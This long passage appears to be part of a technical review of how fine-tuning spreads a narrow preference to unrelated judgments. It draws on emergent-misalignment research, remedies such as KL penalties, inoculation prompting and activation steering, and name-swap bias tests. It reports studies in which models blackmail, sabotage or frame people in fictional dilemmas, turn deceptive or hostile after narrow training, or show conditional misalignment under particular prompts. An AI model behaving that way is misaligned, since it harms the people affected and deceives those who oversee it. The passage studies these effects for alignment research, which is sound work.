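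Ordinary training finds the mixed solution here. Each step adjusts *g* twice as much as *b*, because *g* has twice the effect on the business score. The spread ratio is 4/5, as in the earlier toy model when the shared direction was twice as long as the business one.

Training needs an extra constraint to reach the narrow solution, such as a penalty whenever the cooking score changes. Soligo and colleagues used this kind of penalty, KL regularization, which penalizes large changes from the probabilities the model originally gave to answers.

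Stability is how well a solution survives later changes to the weights. Suppose the penalty has produced the narrow solution, and training then continues without the penalty until the business score reaches 10. The extra training adds 2 to *g* and 1 to *b*, so the cooking score rises from 0 to 4. The narrow preference has become fairly broad without any new kind of data. Disturbing the weights also tests stability. A disturbance one tenth the size of the original change could lower the business score by up to 1.1 for the narrow solution, but by at most 0.5 for the mixed one.

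Training favors the broad change in this example only because *g* has twice the effect of *b*. If *b* had twice the effect of *g*, training would produce a ratio of 0.2. In a language model, changes that affect many subjects may have a similarly large effect on the training examples. One plausible reason is that pre-training has already made general distinctions such as good and bad very strong, because they help to predict so many kinds of text. A distinction like "good at business but not necessarily at anything else" would have been useful much less often.

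### What counts as the simplest solution?

Theorists have studied this kind of selection in much simpler networks, and *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, summarizes their work. When many solutions fit the data, the training algorithm and the form of the model together often select one that is simple in some sense, even when simplicity isn't an explicit goal. What counts as simple depends on how the model is built.

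*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two training regimes in small linear networks. In one, the network reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the other, it reaches a sparse solution, in which most weights are zero. In the two-weight example, the first regime gives the mixed solution, with a ratio of 0.8, and the second gives the fully general one, with a ratio of 1. But if *b* has the larger effect, the second regime leaves *g* at zero and the preference doesn't spread.

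A bias toward simplicity can therefore produce either a broad or a narrow change. The same paper finds that the weights a network has after pre-training, especially their relative scale, help determine which regime fine-tuning falls into. It's unclear how far this applies to large language models, which are much more complicated than these networks.

### Looking for a narrow solution by another route

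Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training might find a narrow solution if it took a different path. They repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) changed during training. It fell smoothly in some runs, while in others it rose and fell in cycles, which might move the model from one solution to another.

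The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial advice better but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. On their largest sets of questions, the biggest advantage was about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Tests with only 24 questions produced apparent advantages of 10 to 19 points, but these shrank as the researchers added questions, so they were probably noise. Runs that had learned the financial advice better generally gave more harmful answers elsewhere.

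This is limited evidence that narrow solutions are hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution. The learning rate also does not particularly favor a narrow change. The experiment suggests that training rarely finds a narrow solution by chance, but it does not show that no such solution exists.

In another test, they trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment on unrelated questions than the most upvoted ones did, but even the upvoted ones caused some. This effect is hard to explain if broad misalignment comes only from learning to do harm. Part of it may be forgetting, in which further training wears away a model's earlier safety training.

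There is some evidence that forgetting matters. On the two larger sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' scores correlated at 0.30 on average with those of the pre-trained model, which had no safety training. If forgetting does matter, a preference for A could spread partly because fine-tuning weakens a general habit of even-handedness, and not because the model learns anything general about A. But nobody seems to have tested this.

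### Where the change appears

Researchers can partly predict which answers will go wrong. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on each test question before any harmful training, and used them to predict how harmless its answers would be after the training. The predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation between questions. When the researchers shuffled the scores, similar predictions accounted for essentially none of it.

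Some of this is unsurprising, because activations encode what a question is about, and it is easier to give a harmful answer about drugs than about train timetables. The researchers also predicted the final score rather than the change in score. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a change that affects every subject equally.

They also compared how training changed the activations on training and test questions. They found the 128 main directions of change on the training questions, then tried to rebuild the change on each test question from these directions and the average change. For the last piece of text in each question, the rebuilt and actual changes had a similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

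The more a test question's representation in the original model resembled those of the training questions, the more its change after training resembled theirs. In the middle of the model, this initial overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how well the researchers could reconstruct the change, compared with 26% in the last layer. Overlap with random directions accounted for less than 5% in both places.

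In the explanation that Zhang and colleagues favor, every training example teaches the model to answer in a new way, and if the examples are too alike to teach it when not to, it answers that way whenever a question looks similar enough to them. A preference for A in business should then affect questions about running a restaurant more than questions about writing sonnets. This would also explain why Li, Dai and colleagues found less harm in answers to questions further from the training data.

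The main weakness is that every model in the activation comparison was trained on harmful data. Without a control trained on harmless answers to the same questions, we can't tell how much of the shared change comes from the harmful content and how much from effects that any fine-tuning might have, such as a change in typical answer length.

### Eight kinds of misbehavior, with controls

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did use such controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, such as bad legal advice and wrong answers to math problems. For 12 of these, they trained a matched control on the same questions with good answers. For the other, insecure code, the control was trained on secure code that mostly answered different requests. They then measured eight kinds of bad behavior with 3,202 test items, leaving out any on the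 subject a model had been trained on.

The score is the increase in how often a model behaves badly after training, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model behaved badly 20% of the time before training and 60% afterward, the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, for a score of 0.5. A negative score means that the model's behavior improved.

| Behavior | Harmful training | Matched control | Difference |
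|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Made-up facts | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.214 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |

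The averages were 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 in the controls, so the broad change came mostly from the content of the answers and very little from fine-tuning on those subjects. The difference between the harmfully trained models and the controls was more than eight times as large for deception as for help with weapons. About a fifth of the difference for deception came from the controls becoming *less* deceptive, which a comparison with the original models would have missed.

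The models differed even more than the behaviors did. Averaged over all the datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, with no clear relationship to size. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on ordinary tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be damage. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in this model those weights weren't added to some of the parts that pass information along the text. The researchers mostly didn't measure how much each model changed on its own training subject, so we can't calculate spread ratios, and a model that barely changed elsewhere may have learned less.

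A single misalignment score can hide most of this pattern. Models trained on wrong math answers gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original research on insecure code, yet their deception score rose by 0.31. Similarly, an experimenter who trained a model to prefer A and then tested only cooking could miss changes in the model's other judgments.

The behaviors tended to rise together. After the researchers removed the average differences between datasets, one shared pattern accounted for 77.5% of the remaining variation. What remained was mainly differences between models, so the pattern may mean only that some models are easier to change than others, not that there is a single scale of good and bad. Deception and help with weapons followed the pattern least closely.

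Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so repeating the training might change some of the individual figures. The averages are more reliable because they cover 104 models trained on harmful data and 104 controls.

### When training stays narrow

Developers often struggle to teach a model to behave well everywhere, which is surprising if broad changes are so easy to make. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

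In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. After they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%.

The training worked much better when the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation. With the best version of these answers, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. But training on situations close to the test did not reduce bad behavior in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. The model seems to have learned how to behave in one kind of dilemma.

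Training carried over better with quite different data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice reduced bad behavior on the test as much as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate of bad behavior on the test was 19%.

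The first training set had a weak result, possibly because it gave the model little to learn. Claude already resisted temptation 78% of the time, and the examples were ordinary model answers with the bad ones filtered out. Fine-tuning changes a model little when the model is already likely to give the training answers. Insecure code presumably changes a model much more, because a well-behaved model would rarely write it unless asked. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on the better answers close to the test did change the model's behavior on that test but didn't improve the audits.

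The two-weight example suggests another reason. Tests of this sort look alike, with a strong goal, a threat and a convenient secret in someone's email. If a model recognizes them easily, a change tied to that kind of scene could be very efficient, as in the version where *b* has the larger effect. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure this, so it remains a conjecture.

Training aimed at one problem doesn't always have a narrow effect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. But the agents had tried to improve several benchmarks at once, which probably discouraged fixes that suited only one. Also, when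 training against deception reduces deception in a new setting, its effect has spread less far than when a taste in music changes a model's answers about criminal justice.

### What in the data seems to matter

The best-supported explanation is the content of the training answers. Domingues and colleagues' controls had the same training settings and, for all but one dataset, the same questions, but hardly changed on average.

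The reasons in the answers also seem to matter, at least for good behavior. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, both the advice and the examples that resembled the test worked far better when the answers included good explanations. But a broad change doesn't require reasons, since training on insecure code without explanations also had broad effects. The effect of the reasons is also hard to separate from that of the general quality of the writing, because the rewriting step could have improved both.

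The similarity of questions helps predict where a change will appear, though less reliably than the 84% figure might suggest. The form of the data can matter too, as Li, Dai and colleagues found less spread when they presented the same content as code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again misalign the models and realign them repeatedly. A difference in length could also make a preference for A look more or less stable than it is.

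Sometimes what a model learned before fine-tuning determines how broadly fine-tuning changes it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. So fine-tuning on the same thousand comparisons that favor A might change many of one model's unrelated judgments and hardly any of another's, depending on what each had already learned about A or about its own role.

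It is still a conjecture that training makes the broad change *because* that change is smaller or more stable. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different data, models and training methods, so nobody has properly compared them. The explanations can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a preference for A spreads less when a model is trained on answers that only name A than when it is trained on answers that praise A's brilliance. The model might have inferred from the praise that the answers come from an admirer of A. But the broad change might also have been more efficient, because "brilliant" already applies to cooks and poets as well as to managers.

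## What keeps a preference within its subject during training?

If training makes a broad change by default, a developer who wants a model to favor A only as a business leader has to add something that discourages favoring A in other ways. The developer can change the training examples, the prompts, the loss, or the model's activations during training. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on a preference for a person. Most tests used emergent misalignment, and those closest to a preference used tastes in art or the writing styles that models reward.

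Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned the model on bad answers in one subject, then counted its harmful answers to new questions in that subject and to general questions. The table shows their results for bad legal advice. A control model trained on good legal advice gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time on legal questions and 0.3% on general ones. The spread ratios are calculated after subtracting these rates.

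| Added to the training | Harmful legal answers | Harmful general answers | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.7% | 25.3% | 1.12 |
| Random general conversations | 21.2% | 2.3% | 0.10 |
| Selected general conversations | 21.7% | 0.8% | 0.02 |
| Penalty for changing answers | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.23 |
| Prompt telling the model to be evil | 18.1% | 16.5% | 0.91 |
| "Evil" direction in the activations | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.19 |

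The ratios are rough, because the two columns come from different questions and each row comes from a single training run. But the remedies ranked in the same order for bad security advice. The general column is misleading on its own. With the "evil" direction, for example, harmful general answers fell to 1.0%, but the model had also hardly learned to give bad legal advice, so there was much less to spread.

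### Contrast examples

Contrast examples are comparisons in which the evidence favors someone other than A and the marked answer picks that person. A model that generally prefers A gets these wrong, so a general preference is no longer the most efficient way to fit the data. Contrast examples also make the training answers look less like an admirer's. They should therefore help whether the preference spreads because it fits the data efficiently or because the model infers an admiring character from the answers.

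The best test of this idea concerns writing style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied preference models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. Each pair of answers in the test differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the pairs.

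Part of the problem seems to come from slightly lopsided training data. When only one answer used a list, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The trained models relied on the five features far more than people did. Across the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A training set that favors A slightly too often outside business could plausibly have a similar effect.

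To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the worse answer. They then trained the models to keep preferring the better answer. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people favored the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The models' scores on a general test of quality hardly changed.

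The gains were also uneven. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, and it rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery. The models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less. Every new example trained them to favor these features less, which increased their disagreement with the human judges. So if A loses every comparison outside business, the model may well learn that A is a bad cook.

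Another likely reason for the modest gains is that GPT-4o added the feature to an answer that raters had already rejected, so a model could often get the new pair right without learning anything about the feature. Contrast examples should work better when only the name changes.

### Mixing in unrelated examples

A developer can also mix ordinary conversations into the training data. These conversations don't mention A, but a change that affects every subject would make the model's answers in them worse, so training would correct it. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, mixing in 5% randomly chosen conversations removed most of the broad misalignment. The model still learned the narrow task about as well as it did without them, though for security advice the share of incoherent answers rose from 19% to 26%.

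Carefully chosen conversations worked better. The researchers first trained a few models to be misaligned, using subjects other than the one they were testing. They scored each candidate conversation by how much less probability the misaligned models gave its answer than the original model did, and kept the conversations with the highest scores. Many of these were refusals, which made the new model incoherent, so the researchers removed the refusals. For a preference, a developer could train a few models to adore A and choose conversations by the same score. This would work only if adoring A affects ordinary conversation.

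Mixing harmless examples into the training data may hide the broad change rather than prevent it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the usual test questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful.

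The same thing happened when GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt that asked for answers as Python code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Training on ordinary chat after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, reduced harmful answers much more. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate with the Python prompt was 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without it.

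A preference for A could behave the same way. All the training comparisons give two names and ask for one, so the model might seem impartial when a user chats about A's cooking but favor A when asked which of two people cooks better.

### A penalty for changing other answers

Another remedy is KL regularization, the kind of penalty that Soligo and colleagues used to reach a narrow solution. In one common form, training reduces

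$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The term *L*_pref is the ordinary training loss, λ sets the penalty's weight, and π and π₀ are the new and original models' probabilities, as in the DPO formula. The sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose the original model chooses A in half of cooking comparisons. If training raises that rate to 65%, the divergence is 0.046. If it raises the rate to 90%, the divergence is 0.37, about eight times as much. The penalty therefore discourages large shifts much more than small ones.

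The penalty's effect depends heavily on which questions the average covers. Kaczér and colleagues used the training questions themselves, so the penalty also weakened the intended training, which is why harmful legal answers fell from 22.7% to 8.7% in their test. To protect other subjects, the average should cover questions about cooking, honesty and other unrelated topics, but not business. The β in DPO does not protect answers about cooking, because it applies only to the training pairs.

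The penalty can prevent the model from learning an unfamiliar task. The researchers also trained the model on algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might mean division. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached 30–38% accuracy on three versions of this task, but with the penalty it scored 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, which the model barely knew, it did slightly better with the penalty than without. A preference for a real executive whom the model already rates highly is probably more like the Faroese case, because it requires only a small change.

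The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues note that in the work by Soligo and colleagues, misalignment became broad again after a little more training without the penalty, as we would expect from the two-weight example. A penalty also preserves the original model's judgments, including its mistakes. If the original model overrated A as a cook because A is rich and famous, the trained model will too.

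A related remedy penalizes changes in the model's activations instead of its answers. It had almost no effect, and after training on bad legal advice with this penalty, 26.8% of the model's answers to general questions were harmful.

### Naming the trait in the prompt

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

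They attribute this to how surprising the training answers are. In simple fine-tuning, the push toward an answer is proportional to one minus its probability. Suppose a model normally chooses A half the time, but 95% of the time with a prompt describing it as adoring A. The prompt then cuts the initial push from 0.5 to 0.05. It also explains the answers, so the model has less reason to infer that it admires A by nature. An irrelevant instruction didn't work, even when it closely resembled an effective one.

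DPO may be different because it compares the model in training with the starting model on the same prompt, so the initial push is just as strong whether or not the prompt mentions adoring A. The instruction might still help by making the change depend on the instruction being present, but Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

One of their experiments comes close to training a preference. They trained models on the unpopular tastes that Woodruff had used, with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The prompt greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the models still expressed the unusual tastes. This probably worked because the prompt named the broad trait and not the tastes. When the preference is for a person, the broad trait and the specific preference are harder to separate. An instruction to adore A explains both A's business wins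 and any praise of A's character equally well, so the model might not learn the business preference either.

Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that brought out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training also suppressed it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to bring out harmful behavior in the starting model, possibly because the model refused. Most models would presumably follow an instruction to adore a chief executive, so such failures should be less of a problem for a preference.

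Results also vary between models. In the table, 16.5% of general answers were still harmful after the remedy. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) used the same remedy on the larger Qwen2.5-32B with insecure code, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero.

### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model can still show the trait when a prompt brings it out. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. That instruction explicitly asks for evil, so some of these answers are just obedience. More worryingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that their inoculated models also gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a direct,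 honest assistant, although neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did.

After inoculation, even an instruction to avoid a trait can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs, but giving the model that instruction again after training raised the rate to almost 100%. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also raised the rate substantially. By analogy, a developer who had inoculated a model with "You adore A" might bring the adoration back by asking it to be impartial about A.

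The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to this risk. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations under different prompts with its activations on the inoculated training examples. This similarity correlated with how often each prompt brought back misalignment, at 0.89 in the smaller of their two models and 0.77 in the larger. For similarity between the texts of the prompts, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51. When the trait was writing in capitals, textual similarity was slightly negatively related to how often the trait returned.

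Two newer versions reduce the problem. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, added the instruction only to examples that showed the unwanted trait. They paired a small set of clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them so that 5% of the data made up 25% of the training. Across six combinations of model and trait, such as sycophancy and dangerous medical advice, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with standard inoculation, and the models kept more of the wanted trait. Labeling errors that put flawed examples in the clean set made the unwanted trait leak more, but errors that added the instruction to clean examples did little harm.

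This seems better suited to a preference than the original method. The clean set could consist of sober comparisons of business records, and the instruction to adore A would accompany only the gushing answers.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the instruction with an invented word that they removed from the model's vocabulary after training, so that users couldn't type it. Typing the English instruction brought back misalignment in 12–32% of answers from models trained with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, but in at most 8% from models trained with the invented word. The new method failed on sycophancy and harassment. The failure on sycophancy is a poor sign for preferences, because sycophancy is closer to favoring a person than bad sports advice is. A prompt describing a malicious character also brought out unpopular tastes in one model about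 as much as it did with other methods. Words related to an invented word can also raise misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models' misalignment score on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.17 to 0.37 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, a word related to the special token in their training prompts.

### Adding a direction during training

Preventive steering applies the same idea to activations. To find a direction for an unwanted trait such as evil, researchers compare the model's activations when it acts evil with those when it acts helpful. They add this direction to the activations throughout training, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait, and stop adding it afterward. If a preference spreads through a general scale of good and bad or through an admiring character, a developer could add a direction for that scale or character.

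How much steering interferes with learning depends on what the model is being taught. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on insecure code, steering reduced harmful general answers from 4.0% to 0.1%, and the model learned to write insecure code almost as well as it did without steering. When they trained it on bad legal advice, it mostly failed to learn to give such advice. In a test with reinforcement learning, a small model's accuracy on math problems rose from 66% to 91% without steering but fell to 38% with strong steering.

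In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of steering beyond the intended trait. They trained three models on data that taught either sycophancy or making up facts. Without steering, trait scores after training were 89–100%. The strongest steering reduced sycophancy to 28–76%, depending on the model, and made-up facts only to 70–95%.

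Steering against made-up facts had a much larger effect on whether the models refused dangerous requests. In one Qwen model, the success rate of such requests fell from 72% to 4%. This side effect was welcome but unintended, and it did not show up in the models' coherence and general knowledge scores. Steering against sycophancy produced smaller changes, which differed in direction between safety tests. A direction for "admires A" could easily affect other judgments too, perhaps how much the model admires anyone.

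### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. If *v* has length one, each step of training replaces the activations *h* with

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

so nothing the model learns can use that direction. In the toy model with a shared direction *g* and a business direction *u₁*, blocking *g* while training changes A's representation leaves only *u₁*. The business score still rises, though half as fast if the two directions are equally long, and the cooking score stays put. A real model may have other ways to spread the preference.

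Drake and Eberstadt summarize earlier work by Casademunt and colleagues, who interpreted the model's internals to find directions to remove. Removing them during training on insecure code reduced broad misalignment about tenfold in a Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model. In Drake and Eberstadt's own test, which Nadaf summarizes, removing a persona direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model kept its narrow coding skill. Narrow learning survived less well in Nadaf's own experiment, where the bad advice disappeared along with the misalignment.

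The main drawback of Casademunt and colleagues' method is the labor it requires. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the method needs special tools for each model and people to interpret what the tools find.

Steering a model's activations away from an unwanted trait during training can strengthen that trait. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions didn't cause a rise. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona was only part of a solution spread across many directions. The logic of preventive steering offers a simpler explanation: training had to push harder toward the persona to overcome the steering, and the extra push remained after the steering was removed. A developer who tried to subtract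 admiration for A during training might end up with a model that admires A more.

### Stopping sooner

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models often learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided any detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe point was step 8 of 40. They counted a point as safe if they detected no difference from a model trained on secure code, so small changes may have gone unnoticed.

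This would help with a preference only if the spread also starts late. In the two-weight example it doesn't, because the business and cooking scores rise together from the start. Stopping halfway, at scores of 2.5 and 2 instead of 5 and 4, would lower A's win rate from 99% to 92% in business and from 98% to 88% in cooking.

### A training set for one chief executive

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn that A is the best chief executive in the shipping industry, without becoming more favorable to A's cooking, honesty or friends. One possible set of 2,000 comparisons for preference optimization, based on the evidence above, is described below. Nobody has tested it.

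| Comparisons | Question | Marked answer |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Who would run this shipping company better, given both records? | A |
| 200 | Who would run this bank better, or who cut costs more, given both records? | The rival, whose record is stronger |
| 250 | Which of two dishes is better, given tasting notes and the cooks' names? | The better dish |
| 250 | Which of two people described an event more accurately, given the facts? | The more accurate person |
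| 250 | Which of two job applicants is stronger, when one is A's friend? | The stronger applicant |
| 250 | Which of two anonymous essays is better? | The better essay |

The questions about cooking, honesty and friends come in pairs that differ only in the names. For example, A cooked the better dish in one version and the worse dish in the other. A model can get both right by reading the tasting notes, but following A's name gets exactly one right. If the model ignored the notes and gave A a score of 4 over the other cook, as in the two-weight example, its average loss on the pair would be 2.02, compared with 0.69 if it had no preference and close to zero if it used the notes correctly. Because A wins half of these comparisons, training on them shouldn't teach the model that A is a bad cook, which was the risk with the style examples.

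All the questions that mention A or a friend should have the same form: two names, some evidence and a request to choose one. Otherwise the form could bring the preference back, as the Python prompt did with insecure code. The reasons for choosing A should cite ship deliveries and profits rather than brilliance. Someone also needs to check the contrasts carefully, because even a few in which A wins with a worse dish would train the model in the bias they are meant to prevent.

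The set leaves out budgeting, where some spread is reasonable. Forcing A to win exactly half of the budgeting comparisons would make the model less accurate.

Contrasts in one subject may not protect another. Suppose that every subject has a weight of its own in addition to the shared weight *g*:

$$\text{business} = 2g + b, \qquad \text{cooking} = 2g + k, \qquad \text{poetry} = 2g + p$$

The training data ask for a business score of 5 and a cooking score of 0, and they contain nothing about poetry. The smallest change that fits has *g* = 1.11, *b* = 2.78, *k* = −2.22 and *p* = 0. The model has learned an exception for cooking, but A's poetry score is still 2.22, a spread ratio of 0.44. If the contrasts cover *n* such subjects, the ratio for an uncovered one is

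$$\frac{4}{5 + 4n}$$

The figure is 0.80 with no contrasts, 0.24 with three subjects and 0.09 with ten. So a fixed number of contrast examples is probably better spread over many subjects than concentrated on cooking. The developer should also keep a few subjects, such as poetry, out of the training data and test the model on those, because a good result on cooking may reflect only what the model learned about cooking.

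## How can people who rely on a model's judgments detect and limit the spread?

Most people who use a model as a judge can't add contrast examples to its training, and they usually don't know what its training data contained. But they control what they ask it, so they can test its judgments and organize its work to limit the damage a preference does.

### A test with swapped names

The basic test keeps the evidence fixed and changes only a name. To check whether a model favors A, the shipping executive, a tester submits the same shipping plan in two separate conversations, once under A's name and once under a stranger's, and subtracts one score from the other. Since the plan is identical, the gap must come from the name. The tester then repeats this with a restaurant menu, and with the name of one of A's friends instead of A's.

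A tester can't swap names in anonymous essays. Comparing scores for two names also cancels out anything the model adds to both, which is why Walther's face ratings couldn't reveal a change in the judge. To check the essay scores, the tester needs an outside reference, such as scores from an earlier version of the model or from human graders.

The table gives invented results for four models on a 100-point scale.

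| Comparison | Narrow preference | Spread across qualities | Spread by association | Change in the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping plan: A's name minus a stranger's | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Menu: A's name minus a stranger's | 0 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu: A's friend's name minus a stranger's | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Anonymous essays that sound like A: new version minus old | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Other anonymous essays: new version minus old | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

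A real model could easily show several of these patterns at once. The essays need two rows because a model that has come to prefer A's manner may raise some scores and lower others, leaving the average unchanged.

In real tests too, a small average effect can combine large, opposite effects on individual documents. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three models score four documents 152 times under each of six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude". Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored documents about 0.1 points lower out of 10 on average when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival model, but one document gained 0.75 points and another lost 0.56. Testers should therefore use many different documents rather than score a few repeatedly.

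The way the text reaches the model can also matter. In a small follow-up on one document, Popov found that Claude's name raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the model opened the text as an uploaded file. So it's best to run the test through the same product that people will use.

### Order, refusals and real merit

When a model compares two options, the effect of their order can look like a preference. If a model picks the first option 80% of the time and A always comes first, A wins 80% of the comparisons even if the model has no preference for A. If every pair is run in both orders, A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, which averages to 50%.

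Whether a test allows ties can change how much bias it finds. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models résumés that differed only in a section hinting at the applicant's ethnic background. When the models had to choose, they mostly took whichever résumé came first, and the ratio between groups' selection rates was 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. But a tie option could also hide a slight preference that would decide who gets hired when there is only one job, so it seems worth running the test both with and without one.

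Refusals can distort the result if the model is more willing to judge a stranger than a public figure. Suppose the tester asks for 100 comparisons of A's cooking with someone else's, and the model refuses 40 of them, mostly when A's dish is worse. If A wins 42 of the remaining 60, the win rate is 70%, but counting each refusal as a tie (half a win) gives 62%. The tester should report how often the model refused for each name. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no refusals in any of its 402,500 answers, but *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that bias tests often lead models to give evasive answers.

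Keeping the evidence fixed removes differences in merit between the documents, but a name can be evidence of merit, so the test should include detailed tasting notes as well as the menu. Testing qualities that are barely correlated in reality also helps. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people who rated videotapes overestimated the correlation between qualities only when the true correlation was small.

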